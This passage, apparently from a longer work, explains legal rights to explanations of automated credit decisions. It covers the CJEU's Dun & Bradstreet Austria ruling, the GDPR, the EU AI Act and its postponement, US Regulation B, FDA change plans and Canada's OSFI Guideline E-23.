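The leading European case on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2025. It began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which found her not creditworthy enough.

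Under the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information to a woman. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected anything it had not already told her, and lost in October 2019. It still gave her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

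The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she could not afford €10 a month. The judgment does not establish why the two results differed. The lender would create a similar contradiction if it explained January's refusal with October's formula, under which the woman qualifies for a loan.

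CK went to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert said she would need her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

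The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet must make this explanation concise and intelligible, however complex its system is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two conflicting results, the company must also explain the difference.

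The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

If the lender were in the EU and its formula alone decided applications, the woman could use this right in October. The lender could tell her which data it used and that either a debt ratio of 0.57 or no missed payment would have been enough for approval in January. The explanation must cover what the lender "actually applied", so it would have to be based on January's formula, not October's. She might see her neighbour's loan file only if an authority or court agreed, because it contains another person's data.

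The right has limits. The GDPR does not guarantee the applicant this information if a loan officer really made the decision. The CJEU also did not adopt the expert's list, so she has no direct way to test whether the lender's answer is true. The judgment came more than five years after CK's first victory, and it only told the Vienna court how to interpret the law. It does not require companies to keep old scoring methods for any set period.

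The GDPR's text is unchanged for now. The European Commission has proposed amendments, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that they are still under negotiation, and Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI, including credit assessment, as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A credit system's log could therefore meet the Act's requirements but lack fields the lender would later want.

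Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. A lender outside those rules that keeps logs for only six months could delete January's logs in July, three months before the woman asks. She could argue that six months does not suit a system whose decisions people may dispute for years, but the Act does not settle the point.

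Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the affected person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

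None of this would help the woman in 2026, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the central rules on high-risk systems. The date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could leave providers only three months to use them before the rules apply.

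The postponement does not formally cover Articles 72 and 86, which are in a different chapter. But both concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. The most sensible reading is that neither article has any practical effect on credit before December 2027.

Even after that, many systems will remain outside the Act. If the lender is already using its model on the starting date, the Act will apply only once somebody significantly changes the model's design. A private lender therefore has a reason to avoid redesigning an old model, even if drift is making it worse. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

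The woman's lender may also fall outside the Act if its formula does not count as AI. Guidelines that the Commission published in 2025 suggest that some established methods, such as logistic regression, do not meet the Act's definition. If the lender's formula does not meet it either, she would have to rely on the GDPR, which does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

### Refused credit in the United States

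Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to explain why they refuse credit. The current rule is in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. It cannot just cite its internal policies or say that her score was too low.

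This would give the woman nothing new in October. If the January letter contained the reasons, she already has them. If it only stated that she could ask for them, the deadline for doing so had passed by early April.

The reasons a lender gives can contain little detail. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires them to describe accurately the factors the lender scored, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A letter to the woman that read "debt-to-income ratio; missed payments" could be enough.

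The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. One method compares an applicant with the average applicant. On January's figures, this method makes the woman's debt ratio the main reason, because it accounts for 0.6 of log-odds, compared with 0.5 for her missed payment.

The other method compares her with people who only just qualified. Suppose they averaged a debt ratio of 0.7 and 0.7 missed payments, which gives log-odds of −0.9 and a risk of 29%. Compared with them, her debt ratio lowers her log-odds by 0.2 and her missed payment raises them by 0.3, so the missed payment is now the only reason. The lender could use either method, so it could honestly give different main reasons for the same refusal.

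The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep consumer applications, refusal notices and statements of reasons for 25 months, so the woman's file should still exist in October. If a computer made the decision using only the data that staff entered, the lender may keep just those data instead of the full application. The rule also covers other recorded information "used in evaluating the application". A lawyer could argue that this includes the formula and the cut-off, but the rule does not name either, so a lender might keep her inputs and lose the means of calculating her risk.

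The CFPB withdrew its guidance on AI on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), it had said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) had said that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on its sample form when none of them was accurate. Explaining the withdrawals, the CFPB (2025) argued that agencies should impose binding duties on the public through regulations, not guidance.

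The withdrawal removed an explicit warning to lenders about AI, but Regulation B still requires specific reasons for a refusal, its commentary still requires them to be accurate, and neither makes an exception for complex models. None of the three main changes that Steptoe describes in the 2026 rule concerns those reasons.

US banks have guidance on continued checks of their models, but it is not binding. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other banking regulators replaced 2011 guidance on models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers validation and monitoring, but states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for not following it. It also excludes generative AI and agents, so even if the lender were a bank, the guidance would not cover a language model that replaced its formula.

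In a separate framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of what it calls Super Intelligence, including in credit decisions. The framework's components include performance monitoring, vendors, and documentation and auditability. It does not give applicants a right to a reason for a credit decision.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical AI raises a different problem, because a regulator approves a device at one moment and the manufacturer may want to retrain it later. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes three parts of such a plan:

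- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The law does not apply to loans, but the idea could help answer the woman's question. In January, the lender could have written down that it would retrain its formula each summer, release the new version only if it passed certain tests, and limit how many past decisions the new version could reverse. An investigator in October could then check whether the lender had planned for the change that helped the woman's neighbour, and whether the new formula had passed the tests.

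The plan would not explain the woman's 31%, and an FDA plan would not explain why software missed a tumour in one patient's scan. The FDA plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the software's accuracy falls, the manufacturer may still have followed the approved plan fully.

### Canada's rule for financial institutions

Canada's approach focuses on how institutions manage their models. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. According to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025), it will apply to every federally regulated financial institution and to all its models, whether built or bought. OSFI's *Backgrounder* says institutions have an 18-month transition period and should apply the principles in proportion to their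 size, complexity and risk.

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model broadly, including statistical techniques and AI, so both the lender's formula and a language model would count. It treats the input data, the processing, and the way the result reaches its users as components of the model. This breadth is useful for changes like the credit bureau's correction of its student loan data, which changes the input data but not the processing.

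E-23 covers a model's whole life, from the reasons for building it through monitoring to its withdrawal. A lender that followed it closely should know in October which formula it was using in January. But the lender owes this duty to OSFI, so the woman could not use the guideline to demand an explanation. Following the guideline might still improve the answer the lender gives her under some other law.

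OSFI may go further than E-23 before the guideline takes effect. Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, reports that OSFI is considering new minimum standards for banks because of the risks from the most advanced models and autonomous agents.

### When somebody else has the evidence

The organisation that must explain a decision may not have the records it needs to do so. Suppose the lender buys a finished credit tool, which another company has built on a hosted language model. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the lender must explain the refusal. It has the woman's application and the letter it sent her, but the tool's provider has the prompt, the retrieved documents and the settings, and the model's developer has the weights.

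Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes this as a gap between legal responsibility and technical reality. Companies that connect AI services to their own software often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt or thresholds that shaped a particular result. The lender may not discover that these records are missing until somebody complains.

Under the GDPR, the duty to explain an automated decision can fall on the company that holds the evidence. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU decided that a score can count as the automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer somebody a contract. That is why CK could pursue Dun & Bradstreet even though the phone company had refused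 her the contract.

US lenders cannot so easily pass on the duty to explain their decisions. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score it bought must disclose the score and the key factors behind it. Under the commentary on Regulation B, it must still give the specific reasons for the refusal. If the applicant's overdue debts were the reason, the lender must be able to identify that and tell the applicant.

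The AI Act closes part of the gap by requiring providers to tell deployers how to collect and interpret a system's logs. Providers must also have written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access the providers need, and the Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Neither the rule on logs nor the rule on agreements clearly obliges a provider to help a deployer reconstruct one decision. The lender would be wise to require that help in its contract, for example by having the provider keep each version for three years and re-run disputed applications.

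The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to order companies to provide access to their systems, explain them and retain documents, and to appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. They do not cover the lender's tool, because one company built the tool and another built the model. Even for the systems they cover, the AI Office has five years from an infringement to use its powers, while companies must keep logs for a minimum of only six months, so a company may already have deleted the relevant logs when it is ordered to retain documents.

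### Understanding or paperwork

These duties appear workable. For about fifty years, American lenders have given specific reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can produce the counterfactual explanation that the CJEU accepts by changing an input and running the model again, without examining the neural network's internal workings. Having to name the factors behind every refusal can also lead a lender to accept some loss of accuracy for a model that makes this easy. Trade secrets are a manageable obstacle when a court can review them in private.

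The opposing argument is that organisations will produce documents that satisfy a rule but explain little. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" explanation was one example, and the city council accepted it. An American refusal letter can name a factor without showing how it affected the decision. A lender can write an excellent monitoring plan for a system that keeps getting worse, just as Brandes's blank record could pass a format check.

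CK's case supports both views. The first explanation she received was of little use, but she could challenge it only because she had a legal right to a better one. Her main difficulty was that she had no practical way to check what the company told her, and neither the European nor the American rules give applicants a quick way to do so.

A regulator could check the explanations instead, by picking 100 refusal letters at random and applying Ozechi's replacement test to the factor each letter names. That would test whether the explanations are true, not just whether they exist. Each test would need the model that made the decision, so the regulator would have to require lenders to keep old versions of their models.

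For the lender in the example, that would cost almost nothing. Privacy law may eventually require the lender to delete the woman's file because it contains her personal data, but the lender could keep the formula indefinitely, since it is only three numbers that identify nobody. If the woman had saved her own papers from January, she could supply the inputs even after the lender had deleted her file. With a hosted language model, she would also need the provider to have kept that version running or in storage, which few of the rules currently require.
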